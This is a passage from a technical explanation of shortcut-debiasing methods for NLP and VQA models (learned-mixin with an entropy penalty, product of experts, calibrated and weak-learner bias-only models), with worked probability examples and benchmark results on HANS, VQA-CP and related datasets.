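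On Dependent, the gate works as intended, falling to 0.00 where the first token is random and averaging 1.91 elsewhere. The main model then gives the label named by a random token an average probability of 34.5%, close to the ideal 33%, and accuracy on the out-of-distribution data is four points higher than with the product of experts. The 1.91 average is somewhat high. A gate of about 1.45 would sharpen the bias-only model's 79% to the correct 90%, while 1.91 sharpens it to 96%.

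### How the gate closes, and the penalty that keeps it open

The loss depends only on the combined distribution, and many pairs of gate and main model produce the same one. For any gate, a flexible enough main model can reach the lowest possible loss by learning

p(y) ∝ P(y | x) / b(y)^g(x).

The loss alone therefore does not determine the gate. The gate can go to 0 while the main model learns P(y | x), including the shortcut, as it would under plain training. The loss does not penalize this outcome, even though it defeats the purpose of the method.

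Clark and colleagues saw this happen in question answering. The average gate was 0.13 on Adversarial SQuAD and 0.25 on the location version of TriviaQA-CP, which they made from a set of trivia questions by removing those about locations from the training data and testing only on them. With the gate nearly closed, learned-mixin did no better than plain training on either test. It gained 1.6 points on a second version of TriviaQA-CP, which holds out questions about people instead.

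Their remedy is the entropy penalty, a term added to the loss:

λ · H(softmax(g(x) log b)).

The entropy H of a distribution z is −Σ z(k) log z(k). It is highest when all labels are equally likely and zero when one label has all the probability. The penalty weight λ sets how much the entropy adds to the loss. With b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), a gate of 0 flattens the bias-only distribution to equal thirds, with an entropy of 1.10. At a gate of 1, the entropy is 0.64, and at a gate of 2, which sharpens the 80% to 97%, it is 0.16. The penalty therefore adds most to the loss when the gate is 0. With the penalty, the average gate rose from 0.13 to 5.16 on Adversarial SQuAD and from 0.25 to 5.01 on the location questions.

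The effect of a gate as large as 5 depends on b. The bias-only model for SQuAD gives the same score to every word of a sentence, so its probabilities are spread thinly over the passage. Clark and colleagues suggest that the main model can often scale up such a weak prediction without much harm. If one sentence is 1.5 times as likely as another, a gate of 5 makes it 7.6 times as likely. With b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the same gate would reduce the combined probability of the other two labels to less than one in ten thousand.

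### What too large a gate does

The correct label does not appear in the penalty, which pushes the gate up even on inputs where the shortcut is wrong. Nor does the penalty stop at 1, the value at which an accurate bias-only model exactly accounts for the shortcut. To see the consequence, suppose that the independence assumption holds and b is accurate. The optimum then becomes

p(y) ∝ [P(y | r) / P(y)] · b(y)^(1 − g(x)),

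where r is the input without the shortcut. The bracket is what the plain product aims at, and the last factor is the share of the shortcut that stays in the main model. A gate below 1 leaves part of the shortcut in place. Above 1 the exponent is negative, and the main model learns to avoid the shortcut's label.

The table shows this for b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) when the input contains nothing useful except the shortcut, so the ideal answer is 33% for every label.

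| Gate | Bias-only probability after the gate | Entropy | Main model's probability for the shortcut's label at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.10 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.97 | 59% |
| 1 | 80% | 0.64 | 33% |
| 2 | 97% | 0.16 | 6% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.03 | 0.8% |

A large gate can outweigh good evidence from the rest of the input. Suppose that evidence gives the shortcut's label a probability of 90% and each of the others 5%. The shortcut and the content agree, so the label is almost certainly correct. At a gate of 2, the main model's optimum gives that label 53%. At a gate of 3, it gives the label only 12%, so the main model gets an easy example wrong.

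In principle, no finite gate minimizes the penalized loss, because the main model can compensate for every increase in the gate without raising the cross-entropy, while the penalty keeps shrinking towards zero. In practice, the pressure to increase the gate weakens quickly, since most of the entropy is gone by a gate of 2 in this example, and training ends long before the gate could become very large. The gate's final value therefore depends on the penalty weight, the length of training and how easily the main model can compensate, not on how strong the shortcut is.

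Xiong and colleagues point out that a trainable gate removes the plain product's theoretical guarantee that an accurate bias-only model leads to a main model free of the shortcut, because the bias-only model's properties alone no longer determine what the main model learns. Consistent with this, better-calibrated bias-only probabilities helped the plain product but not learned-mixin in their experiments on HANS. But the guarantee requires independence, and on Dependent, where independence fails, learned-mixin did better than the plain product.

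### The result on VQA-CP v2

Learned-mixin had its greatest success in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image. A model can take a shortcut by guessing from the question alone, since the answer to "What sport..." is usually "tennis". VQA-CP v2 ("changing priors") rearranges an existing dataset, VQA v2, so that such guesses fail. Its makers grouped the examples by answer and question type, meaning one of 65 opening phrases, and put each group entirely in either the training or the test data. As a result, the most common answer to "What sport..." is "tennis" in the training data and "skiing" in the test data.

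Clark and colleagues used a bias-only model that reads only the question type. Their main model was BottomUpTopDown, a standard system that represents the image as a set of detected objects. Because it scores every candidate answer separately, they treated each answer as its own two-way classification. The accuracies on the test data were:

| Training method | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 39.18 |
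| Product of experts | 39.93 |
| Weight 1 − b(y) | 40.06 |
| Learned-mixin | 48.69 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 52.05 |

Product-of-experts gained less than a point, learned-mixin gained nearly ten, and the entropy penalty added three more. The best earlier method listed, which trains against an adversary that is given only the question, had reached 42.33.

Across the test data, the gate was also generally higher where the bias-only model's expected accuracy was higher (rank correlation 0.77). For "Is this a...?" questions, the shortcut's answer is "no". The gate was 4.65 on "Is this a black bear?", where "no" is correct, and 0.00 on "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" makes no sense. The penalty raised these values to 5.96 and 0.48. It also raised the gate on questions where the shortcut fails. For a picture of 17 birds, where the shortcut's answer to "How many birds?" is 2, the gate rose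 from 0.17 to 1.95. At values this far above 1, the optimum starts to push the main model away from the shortcut's answer.

### Why the VQA-CP gains are doubtful

A main model that avoids the shortcut's answer has an advantage on VQA-CP. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for a given question type, the test answer frequencies are roughly the inverse of the training frequencies. A method can exploit this without understanding images any better. The paper demonstrated this with deliberately useless baselines, including one that draws answers at random with the training frequencies inverted and another that discards a normally trained model's top answer.

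| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 48.8 | 72.8 | 14.6 | 45.6 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |
| Plain training, top answer struck out | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |

Learned-mixin +H gains 30 points over plain training on yes/no questions and 19 on number questions, but inverted guessing beats it on both. On the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for inverted guessing to work, it gains three points, or only 0.9 against the slightly stronger baseline listed in *Towards Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022). Most of the entropy penalty's contribution comes from the number questions, where it adds 16.5 points, compared with 1.4 on the remaining questions and nothing on yes/no questions. One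 would expect this pattern if the penalty pushed the gate past 1 and the overshoot raised scores on the test data, though no one has tested this explanation directly.

Teney and colleagues also criticize the usual way of measuring in-distribution accuracy on this benchmark, which is to train a second copy of the model on the original VQA v2 and test that copy. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, which makes its answers more balanced and the shortcut weaker. A method that inverts the training frequencies therefore loses less accuracy there than it would on in-distribution data from VQA-CP. Even so, learned-mixin +H scores 56.4 on VQA v2, seven points below the plain model in *Towards Robust Visual Question Answering*. Without the penalty it scores 63.3, almost as high as plain training.

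Later benchmarks keep the natural training data and test on questions where a shortcut fails. In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) did this with GQA, a set of automatically generated questions about real photographs. They grouped questions by context, such as the color of roses, and scored the rare answers in each group separately. They used each group's answer frequencies as the bias-only model, so the rare answers are the ones for which the shortcut fails. BottomUpTopDown's accuracy on these answers was 42.1% after plain training, 32.2% with learned-mixin and 30.8% with the plain product. Its accuracy on the common answers also fell, from 49.1% to 35.9% and 34.5%. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that keeping a model from learning frequent patterns does not necessarily help it with rare ones.

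*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced nine such test sets built from VQA v2, each for a different shortcut based on the question, the objects in the image or both. Learned-mixin +H did better than its plain main model on three of the nine and worse on six. Its average was 45.9, compared with 46.8 for plain training, and its in-distribution accuracy fell from 65.2 to 56.9. Even on the test set for question types, the one shortcut that the bias-only model covers, it gained only 0.9 points, compared with ten on VQA-CP in the same experiments.

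Dancette, Cadene and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, mined VQA v2 for simple rules, such as answering "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. They found about 1.1 million rules, roughly 90% of which combine words with objects. Learned-mixin +H gained 0.35 points on the 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer, but lost 3.6 points on the questions that at least one rule answers correctly.

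Part of the difference has two innocent explanations. The rearrangement makes the question-type shortcut stronger in VQA-CP's training data than in natural data, so any debiasing method has more bias to correct. Also, a bias-only model that reads question types doesn't help against shortcuts that depend on other cues, such as rackets. Neither explains the result on GQA, where the bias-only model captured the tested shortcut and accuracy still fell by ten points.

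Learned-mixin +H may also remove useful patterns. In *MUTANT*, Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) trained on altered copies of images and questions, which raised accuracy on VQA-CP. Adding learned-mixin +H lowered it. They suspect the method weakened useful patterns that the altered examples had introduced.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The right weight for the entropy penalty varies widely. Clark and colleagues used 0.005 for Excluder and Dependent, 0.01 for Indicator, 0.03 for HANS, 0.2 and 0.4 for the two versions of TriviaQA-CP, 0.36 for VQA-CP and 2.0 for Adversarial SQuAD. In the example with b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), opening the gate from 0 to 1 lowers the entropy by 0.46. This changes the loss by a negligible 0.002 at a weight of 0.005, but by 0.92 at a weight of 2.0, which is nearly the whole cross-entropy of a random guess among three labels.

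Clark and colleagues chose the penalty weights by their results on the out-of-distribution test sets. This conflicts with the premise that the method needs no examples from the test distribution, which they acknowledge as "an important caveat". They would have preferred development data with a related but not identical shift, but none of their datasets had any, so they followed earlier work on VQA-CP. They report the results anyway to show how much the penalty can matter. The caveat applies only to learned-mixin +H, because the plain product and learned-mixin without the penalty have no such weight to tune.

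How much this selection inflates the scores of learned-mixin +H is unknown, but there is evidence for other methods. Si and colleagues tested a method that balances the training data with an auxiliary task. It beat plain training by 0.2 points when they picked the best version of each model on the shifted test sets, but trailed by 1.2 points when they picked on in-distribution data. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods, including a close relative of learned-mixin but not learned-mixin itself, and found them highly sensitive to the choice of tuning data.

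Kervadec and colleagues made a shifted validation set for GQA as well as a shifted test set, which gave them the kind of development data that Clark and colleagues lacked. When they tuned the entropy penalty on this validation set, every weight they tried worsened the results, so the learned-mixin scores above are from training without the penalty.

*Mind the Trade-off* had no development data for tuning, so it reused the published weight of 0.03 for MNLI, and Xiong and colleagues adopted it from there. A weight that came from the HANS test set was thus also used for a different shortcut, the give-away words in the hypothesis, and it did not transfer well. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, in-distribution accuracy with a bias-only model for word overlap stayed at 84.1%, almost the same as with plain training. With a hypothesis-only model and the same weight, it fell to 80.5%, as it did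 in *Mind the Trade-off*.

Tuning on in-distribution data would avoid using the test set, but it would favor leaving out the penalty. The shortcut helps on that data, so a main model that has learned it scores higher. In every experiment for which Clark and colleagues report in-distribution accuracy, learned-mixin scores higher without the penalty than with it.

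## How the bias-only model's errors reach the main model

Learned-mixin can raise or lower the weight of the bias-only model on each input. The plain product of experts cannot, so any errors in the bias-only probabilities affect what the main model learns. The bias-only model may be overconfident or underconfident in what the shortcut predicts, and it may also have learned more than the shortcut.

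### Too much or too little confidence

In the earlier example, a shortcut indicates the correct one of two equally common labels 90% of the time. If the input contains nothing else of use, the main model's optimal probabilities are the true label probabilities divided by b, then rescaled to sum to 1. When the bias-only model accurately gives the indicated label 0.9, the quotients are 0.9/0.9 and 0.1/0.1, so the main model gives each label 50% and ignores the shortcut. When the bias-only model is overconfident and gives the indicated label 0.99, the quotients are 0.9/0.99 and 0.1/0.01. The main model then gives that label only 8%, so it has learned to contradict the shortcut. When the bias-only model is underconfident and gives the indicated label 0.7, the quotients are 0.9/0.7 and 0.1/0.3, and the main model still gives that label 79%.

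The table adds cases in which the rest of the input gives one label a 70% probability. The last three columns give the main model's probability for the label the shortcut indicates.

| b for the indicated label | Rest of the input is uninformative | Rest favors the indicated label | Rest favors the other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 79% | 90% | 62% |
| 0.9 (accurate) | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 18% | 4% |

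The main model follows the shortcut when b is 0.7, even if the rest of the input favors the other label. Raising b to 0.99 makes it reject the label the shortcut indicates, even if the rest of the input supports that label.

Clear evidence can outweigh such errors. When b is 0.99, the main model still chooses the indicated label if the rest of the input gives that label a probability above 92%. Smaller errors may not change any answers. If the rest of every input gives one label a probability of at least 70%, the main model still answers every input correctly for any b between about 0.80 and 0.95, though with the wrong confidence.

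Xiong and colleagues proved two theorems, both for two labels and a main model at its optimum. The first also assumes that the labels are equally common and that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label. It applies to a group of inputs that all have the same bias-only probability and nearly the same true probability given the shortcut. The group's calibration error is the gap between the bias-only probability and the actual share of the label. Once this error passes a threshold, the main model agrees less often with the label favored by the rest of the input as the error grows, though strictly the proof shows only that agreement cannot rise. The threshold is higher when the rest of the input is clearer. In the example with 70% evidence, it is about 0.10 for an underconfident model and 0.05 for an overconfident one.

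The second theorem concerns in-distribution accuracy and does not need the independence assumption. The best in-distribution classifier picks the most probable label given the whole input. The main model disagrees with that classifier exactly when b gives this label more than its true probability. In the earlier case, where the shortcut points to B but the rest of the input gives A 70%, the true probability of B is 79%. An accurate b gives B 90%, so the main model answers A. If b gives B only 70%, the main model answers B.

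Correcting an overconfident bias-only model can improve both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, while correcting an underconfident one can improve only out-of-distribution accuracy and may reduce in-distribution accuracy.

### Calibrating the bias-only model first

Xiong and colleagues checked the calibration of the usual bias-only models by grouping their predictions by probability and comparing the probabilities in each group with how often the label was correct. The average gap was 9.8 percentage points for the word-overlap model used for HANS, 7.1 for a claim-only model on FEVER, 3.0 for a hypothesis-only model on MNLI, and 7.4 for a weak learner, a BERT trained on only 2,000 MNLI examples. The word-overlap model and the weak learner were overconfident, and the hypothesis-only model was underconfident.

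To fix this, they add a stage between training the bias-only model and training the main model. They tried two standard methods. Temperature scaling divides all the bias-only model's scores by one number, the temperature, chosen to minimize the cross-entropy. A temperature of about 2.1 would turn 99% into 90%. This is the same as using a constant gate of 1 divided by the temperature, except that the bias-only model's accuracy determines the gate and the main model doesn't affect it. Dirichlet calibration is more flexible. It multiplies the log-probabilities by a matrix, fitted the same way, and then applies the softmax again.

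Temperature scaling reduced the four gaps to between 2.4 and 7.7 points, and Dirichlet calibration to between 0.9 and 4.5. The table gives the plain product's accuracy with each version, first on the out-of-distribution test set and then in-distribution. All figures are averages of five runs.

| Bias-only model and test set | Plain training | Product, uncalibrated | Product, temperature scaling | Product, Dirichlet |
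|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, HANS | 61.2 / 84.2 | 68.1 / 82.8 | 69.1 / 83.9 | 70.7 / 84.1 |
| Weak learner, HANS | 61.2 / 84.2 | 69.0 / 80.7 | 69.9 / 82.1 | 70.7 / 82.3 |
| Hypothesis-only, hard MNLI | 76.8 / 84.2 | 79.4 / 83.2 | 79.6 / 82.9 | 79.4 / 82.7 |
| Claim-only, FEVER-Symmetric version 1 | 56.5 / 87.1 | 62.0 / 84.0 | 63.3 / 82.0 | 65.9 / 87.1 |
| Claim-only, FEVER-Symmetric version 2 | 63.9 / 87.1 | 65.9 / 84.0 | 66.4 / 82.0 | 69.1 / 87.1 |

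In-distribution accuracy on MNLI rose with the two overconfident models and fell slightly with the underconfident one, as the second theorem predicts. The FEVER figures are harder to interpret because label frequencies differ between the development and training data.

The out-of-distribution gains are mostly small. On HANS, the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 to 3.4 points, so a one-point gain from temperature scaling could be chance. The larger gains come from Dirichlet calibration, which can also change the label the bias-only model predicts. It raised the word-overlap model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so some of the benefit may come from a more accurate bias-only model rather than better calibration. For the weak learner, Xiong and colleagues also stopped the calibrated runs one epoch early, after observing that they converged faster on the challenge data.

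They found no consistent gain on photographs with a bias-only model that relies on texture. They suggest that people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a bird but often disagree about entailment. When labels are clear, calibration errors can be larger before they do harm.

Calibration has not become routine. Mathew, for instance, uses the raw confidence of a hypothesis-only model. The paper gives two different accuracies for this model, 57.7% and 45.8%.

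### When the bias-only model learns the task

Even a well-calibrated bias-only model can harm the main model. If the bias-only model has learned something true about the task, dividing by its probabilities removes that knowledge from the main model along with the shortcut.

He et al. compared three bias-only models on SNLI. The first was the hypothesis-only BERT. The second used hand-made features of both sentences, such as which words they share, whether "not" appears and how much their lengths differ. The third was the bag-of-words classifier, which reads both sentences. The main models were BERT; ESIM, a recurrent network that uses word order; and Decomposable Attention, which compares individual words and ignores their order. The table gives in-distribution accuracy on SNLI.

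| Bias-only model | Its own accuracy | BERT | ESIM | Decomposable Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | – | 90.8 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| Hypothesis-only | 61.8 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 83.9 |
| Hand-made features | 76.7 | 86.5 | 79.2 | 75.0 |
| Bag of words | 81.2 | 84.7 | 62.3 | 62.6 |

A more accurate bias-only model can make the main model worse. When a bias-only classifier is right 81% of the time on a three-way task, some of that accuracy comes from real evidence rather than the crowdworkers' habits. As He and colleagues point out, the words of a sentence narrow down what it can mean even without their order. "Dog" and "animal" are real evidence for entailment, and the main model learns less from them if the bias-only model already accounts for them.

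BERT lost only 6 points when trained against the bag-of-words model, while ESIM lost nearly 26. He et al. attribute such differences to the capacity of the main model. Decomposable Attention is close to a bag-of-words model, so it has little left to learn. That doesn't explain ESIM's loss, which was just as large even though ESIM reads word order. Pretraining may be what helps BERT. Another possible reason, based on the second theorem, is that a main model keeps its answer after the division if it can become nearly certain of the correct label. If the true probability of a label is 99%, even b = 0.95 doesn't change the answer.

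The loss of useful knowledge also shows up outside the training distribution. He et al. trained models on MNLI and tested them on sentence pairs where an irrelevant phrase containing "not" had been added to the hypothesis. After training against the bag-of-words model, Decomposable Attention's F1 score on contradictions fell from 47.3 to 21.4, while BERT's barely changed.

A bias-only model that has learned only the shortcut should fail completely where the shortcut fails. The model with hand-made features did, with an F1 score of zero for non-entailment on HANS. The bag-of-words model scored between 16 and 39 on the three parts of HANS, so it had learned something besides word overlap. This check is simple but requires out-of-distribution data.

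### Frozen or trained together

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train the bias-only and main models jointly, with two losses per batch. The bias-only model's cross-entropy updates only that model's own parameters, while the cross-entropy of the combined distribution updates only the main model. The bias-only model can be a small classifier on top of the main model's sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector, so there is no need to build and train a separate system first.

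The bias-only loss falls when the label becomes easier to predict from the hypothesis alone. If this loss could update the shared encoder, it would train the encoder to emphasize negations and other words that give away the label. The main model uses the same vectors, so the shortcut would be readily available to it too. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore stop the gradient of the bias-only loss before it reaches any shared parameters. The combined loss still trains the encoder, and the small bias-only classifier uses the resulting vectors.

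The combined loss also shouldn't update the bias-only model, because it depends only on the sum of the two models' scores. If it updated both, the main model could learn the shortcut while the bias-only model unlearned it, without changing the combined distribution. Learned-mixin has this problem because the combined loss updates its gate.

Joint training has drawbacks. The bias-only probabilities keep changing, and early in training they are probably close to uniform, so the combined loss is almost the same as the plain one. The main model may then start to learn the shortcut and have to unlearn it later. Calibration is also harder because there is no finished bias-only model to calibrate. Xiong and colleagues left joint training out of their analysis because its effect on the main model is difficult to quantify. In practice, joint training performs about as well as training with a frozen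 bias-only model. On HANS, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reached 66.3% with joint training, compared with 67.9% for the frozen model of Clark and colleagues.

Combining several bias-only models can cause an error even if each one is well calibrated. Suppose two of them respond to the same cue in a task with two labels, and each gives the label it indicates a probability of 90%. Their product gives that label 98.8%, as if the cue were two independent pieces of evidence, and the main model's optimal probability for the label falls from 50% to 10%. Multiplying in a second bias-only model is therefore safe only if it covers a different shortcut.

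### A weak learner in place of a known shortcut

All the bias-only models so far, except the one trained on 2,000 examples, require someone to identify the shortcut first. Sanh and colleagues avoid this by using a model that is too small to learn much beyond shortcuts. Their weak learner, the two-layer BERT with 4 million parameters, trains on the same data as the main model and sees the full input. It classified 67% of the MNLI development set correctly, compared with 84% for the main model under plain training.

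Most of the 1,000 confident errors sorted by hand followed the negation and word-overlap shortcuts. For example, the weak learner predicted contradiction for "Jon didn't say anything" although the premise describes Jon standing in silence. It also often predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained a negative word such as "dull" or "boring". The researchers had not set out to find this shortcut, which shows the appeal of the approach. But they mainly checked for shortcuts from earlier papers, so they could not establish what else the weak learner had learned.

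The product of experts gives the largest gradients to the examples that the bias-only model gets confidently wrong. These examples also overlap with a group that an earlier study found hard to learn, and many examples in that group are mislabeled.

The table shows the results for MNLI and HANS, averaged over six runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | Hard MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
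| Main model, plain training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 |
| Weak learner alone | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 46.7 |
| Main model, product | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
| Main model, product and plain loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 |

The weak learner almost always predicts "entailment" on HANS. Training against it more than doubled the main model's accuracy on the non-entailed half, but lowered it by 17 points on the entailed half and 3 points on MNLI. Overall accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, slightly above the 67.9% that Clark and colleagues reached with features designed for word overlap.

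The improvement was uneven. In the non-entailed half, the main model got 75% of the lexical overlap examples right but only 36% of the subsequence examples. It did not improve on the hard MNLI set, where the hypothesis-only shortcut fails. With the plain loss added, accuracy was 0.6 points higher than after plain training on that set but 0.3 points lower on its mismatched version. Nearly half of the weak learner's confident errors involved a negation, but training against the weak learner did little to reduce reliance on the hypothesis.

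For the last row of the table, Sanh and colleagues added the main model's plain cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.3, to the product loss. The added term makes the main model rely more on the shortcut. In the example with a 90% shortcut and no other useful information, the plain loss alone would lead the main model to give the label indicated by the shortcut a probability of 90%, the product loss 50%, and the two together about 71%. The measured accuracies on HANS also lie between those of the two separate losses. Increasing the weight of the plain loss raises accuracy on MNLI but lowers it on HANS.

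For question answering, the same methods gave these F1 scores:

| Model | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, plain training | 88.7 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| Weak learner alone | 41.1 | 16.0 | 18.6 |
| Main model, product | 83.1 | 54.9 | 58.4 |
| Main model, product and plain loss | 86.5 | 56.8 | 61.0 |

Training with the product alone lowered the SQuAD score by 5.6 points and barely raised the scores on the adversarial sets. Adding the plain loss improved all three scores, and the main model did two to three points better on the adversarial sets than after plain training. Sanh and colleagues suspect that the weak learner had learned useful information that the main model should not lose entirely. If so, He and colleagues had the same problem with the bag-of-words model.

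On FEVER-Symmetric, product-of-experts training raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.0% but lowered in-distribution accuracy from 85.6% to 82.0%. With the plain loss added, accuracy was 57.9% on FEVER-Symmetric and 85.3% in-distribution.

Sanh and colleagues also trained on SNLI and tested on other NLI datasets. Product-of-experts training raised accuracy from 69.7% to 74.1% on SciTail, which comes from science exam questions. But it lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 49.3% on a diagnostic set that covers many kinds of inference, and from 81.2% to 78.1% on the hard SNLI set. A weak learner can raise accuracy on one new dataset and lower it on another, and nothing in the training data indicates which will happen.

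### How weak the weak learner has to be

Sanh and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with larger weak learners, up to 41 million parameters. At first, strengthening the weak learner made the main model better on HANS and slightly worse on MNLI. With the largest weak learner, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed half of HANS, but only 3% on the entailed half and 28% on MNLI.

The main model scored 97% because it answered something other than "entailment" nearly every time, not because it understood the examples. Its overall HANS score was 50%, the same as guessing, and on MNLI it scored below the 33% that guessing would give.

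According to Sanh and colleagues, the collapse happens because a stronger weak learner gets more of the training examples confidently right, which leaves the main model with smaller gradients on average and fewer confident errors to learn from. Overconfidence probably contributes too, since a larger weak learner can memorize part of its training data and then assign probabilities that are too high on those examples. If the weak learner's probabilities were as good as possible, the main model would have nothing left to learn and would end up near 33%. To fall below that, it has to avoid the weak learner's answers, as it does in the example with a b of 0.99.

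A collapse this severe is easy to detect with in-distribution data. A smaller one is harder to detect, because a moderate drop in MNLI performance could mean that the main model has either stopped using a shortcut or lost useful knowledge. Using a weak learner avoids having to specify the shortcut, but someone still has to choose how weak the learner should be.

### Other ways to keep it weak

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, limit the amount of training data instead of the model's size. Their weak learner has the same architecture as the main model but trains on only a small random sample, 2,000 examples for MNLI. They had found that BERT learns easy cues first. When they added a digit to 30% of the MNLI examples, usually one that matched the label, BERT soon scored close to 100% on test examples with the right digit and close to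 0% on those with a wrong one.

Stopping early left the weak learner underconfident. After one pass through 5,000 examples, it gave most of its predictions a probability of around 40%, close to the 33% of a uniform guess, which would make the product loss almost the same as plain training. Utama and colleagues therefore made several passes through a smaller sample to get more confident predictions. But Xiong and colleagues found that such a weak learner, having memorized its sample, was overconfident, and they got better results after calibrating it.

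They also gradually reduce the weak learner's influence during training, which they call annealing. They raise b to a power that starts at 1 and falls steadily, so that the main model learns more from the easy examples towards the end. If the power fell to 0, training would end with the plain loss and the main model could pick up the shortcut again, so they recommend keeping the final power close to 1. As with the added plain loss, annealing raised accuracy on MNLI, from 80.7% to 81.9%, but lowered it on HANS, from 68.5% to 66.8%.

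The mixed-capacity ensembles that Clark and colleagues introduced in 2020 train a small and a large model together from the start. The combined loss updates both models, unlike in the joint training of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. Clark and colleagues also add the small model's own loss, with a weight of 0.2, to steer simple patterns into that model. They try to make the two models independent given the label. In every batch, they refit each model's last layer to predict the label as well as it can alone, and then multiply the two models' predictions. If both models use the same cue, the product counts it twice and fits the labels badly. Training can reduce this error by removing the cue from one of them.

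On MNLI, with a bag-of-words network as the small model, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS and from 75.6% to 77.6% on the hard set, while in-distribution accuracy fell by one point. The independence step added little to this gain, since accuracy was still 64.3% and 77.2% without it. The step made a larger difference on VQA-CP, a benchmark where avoiding the shortcut's answer raises accuracy, and it slightly lowered out-of-distribution accuracy in a test on animal photographs. The method also depends on the small model being weak. Clark and colleagues got no benefit from using the third or sixth layer of BERT instead of the bag-of-words network, and two models of equal size often did worse than plain training.

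In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) change what the weak learner predicts. They found that a classifier that chooses among all the labels picks up shortcuts more slowly than one that answers yes or no for a single label, and starts to solve the harder examples sooner. Both tendencies are undesirable in a weak learner, so they train one small yes-or-no classifier, a "bias expert", for each label. An ordinary weak learner sets the weights of the experts' training examples. The expert for contradiction, for instance, trains with more weight on contradictions that are easy for the weak learner and on examples with other labels that are hard for it, which discourages the expert from learning the other labels' shortcuts. A softmax over the experts' outputs gives b, and the main model trains with the product loss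 and the added plain loss.

Jeon and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, using BERT as the main model each time. Their third task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. PAWS, its out-of-distribution test set, contains pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Each cell lists out-of-distribution accuracy, then in-distribution accuracy.

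| Method | HANS / MNLI | FEVER-Symmetric / FEVER | PAWS / Quora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 62.4 / 84.5 | 63.1 / 85.6 | 33.5 / 91.0 |
| Utama and colleagues, with annealing | 66.8 / 81.9 | 65.8 / 85.9 | 56.3 / 86.1 |
| Sanh and colleagues, with plain loss | 67.9 / 83.3 | 65.7 / 84.8 | 46.4 / 88.0 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 72.6 / 82.7 | 68.1 / 85.6 | 58.1 / 86.8 |

The FEVER-Symmetric scores are higher than those in Sanh and colleagues' paper, apparently because they come from the second version of the test set.

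Compared with Sanh and colleagues' result, accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS rose from 41% to 52%, while accuracy on the entailed half fell by only one point. The gain therefore does not repeat the collapse seen with the 41-million-parameter weak learner. When Jeon and colleagues shortened the experts' training, they matched Sanh and colleagues' 83.3% on MNLI and still reached 71.0% on HANS.

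A setting in their method controls how strongly the weak learner's confidence affects the weights, and its best value differs widely between tasks. They used 0.2 for MNLI, 0.01 for FEVER and 0.3 for the Quora questions. On MNLI, values above 0.2 lowered accuracy both in-distribution and on HANS. A weak learner is meant to remove the need for information about the shortcut, but they leave open how to choose the setting without that information.

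## Results on natural language inference: HANS and the hypothesis-only hard sets

HANS tests whether an NLI model relies on word overlap, and the hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI test whether it relies on give-away words in the hypothesis. Plain product-of-experts training raises BERT's accuracy on both kinds of test when the bias-only model captures the shortcut being tested. But the gain on HANS is modest, varies widely between runs, and may come partly from the model predicting "entailment" less often in general.

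### Building a word-overlap model

For HANS, Clark and colleagues use a linear classifier with five hand-built features. Two binary features indicate whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. A third is the percentage of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. The last two are the average and maximum word-vector distance between words and their closest counterparts in the other sentence, so that near-synonyms also count as partial overlap.

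Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use similar features but add one for the constituent rule, which checks whether the hypothesis is a subtree of the premise's parse tree. Their classifier is a small nonlinear network.

Clark and colleagues also force the bias-only model to give neutral and contradiction the same probability, because HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. If b is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), multiplying by b changes the odds of entailment against the other two labels, but not the odds of neutral against contradiction. The main model therefore has to learn to tell neutral from contradiction by itself, as in plain training. Without the constraint, the bias-only model could use overlap to separate those two labels too, and the main model would learn less about a distinction that HANS doesn't test.

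### Clark and colleagues' results on HANS

The table gives accuracy on HANS over eight runs, and average accuracy on the matched MNLI development set.

| Main model and training method | HANS, average | HANS, lowest to highest run | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain training | 62.4 | 58.0 to 66.0 | 84.2 |
| BERT, weight 1 − b(y) | 69.2 | 62.5 to 74.5 | 83.5 |
| BERT, product of experts | 67.9 | 60.6 to 71.5 | 83.0 |
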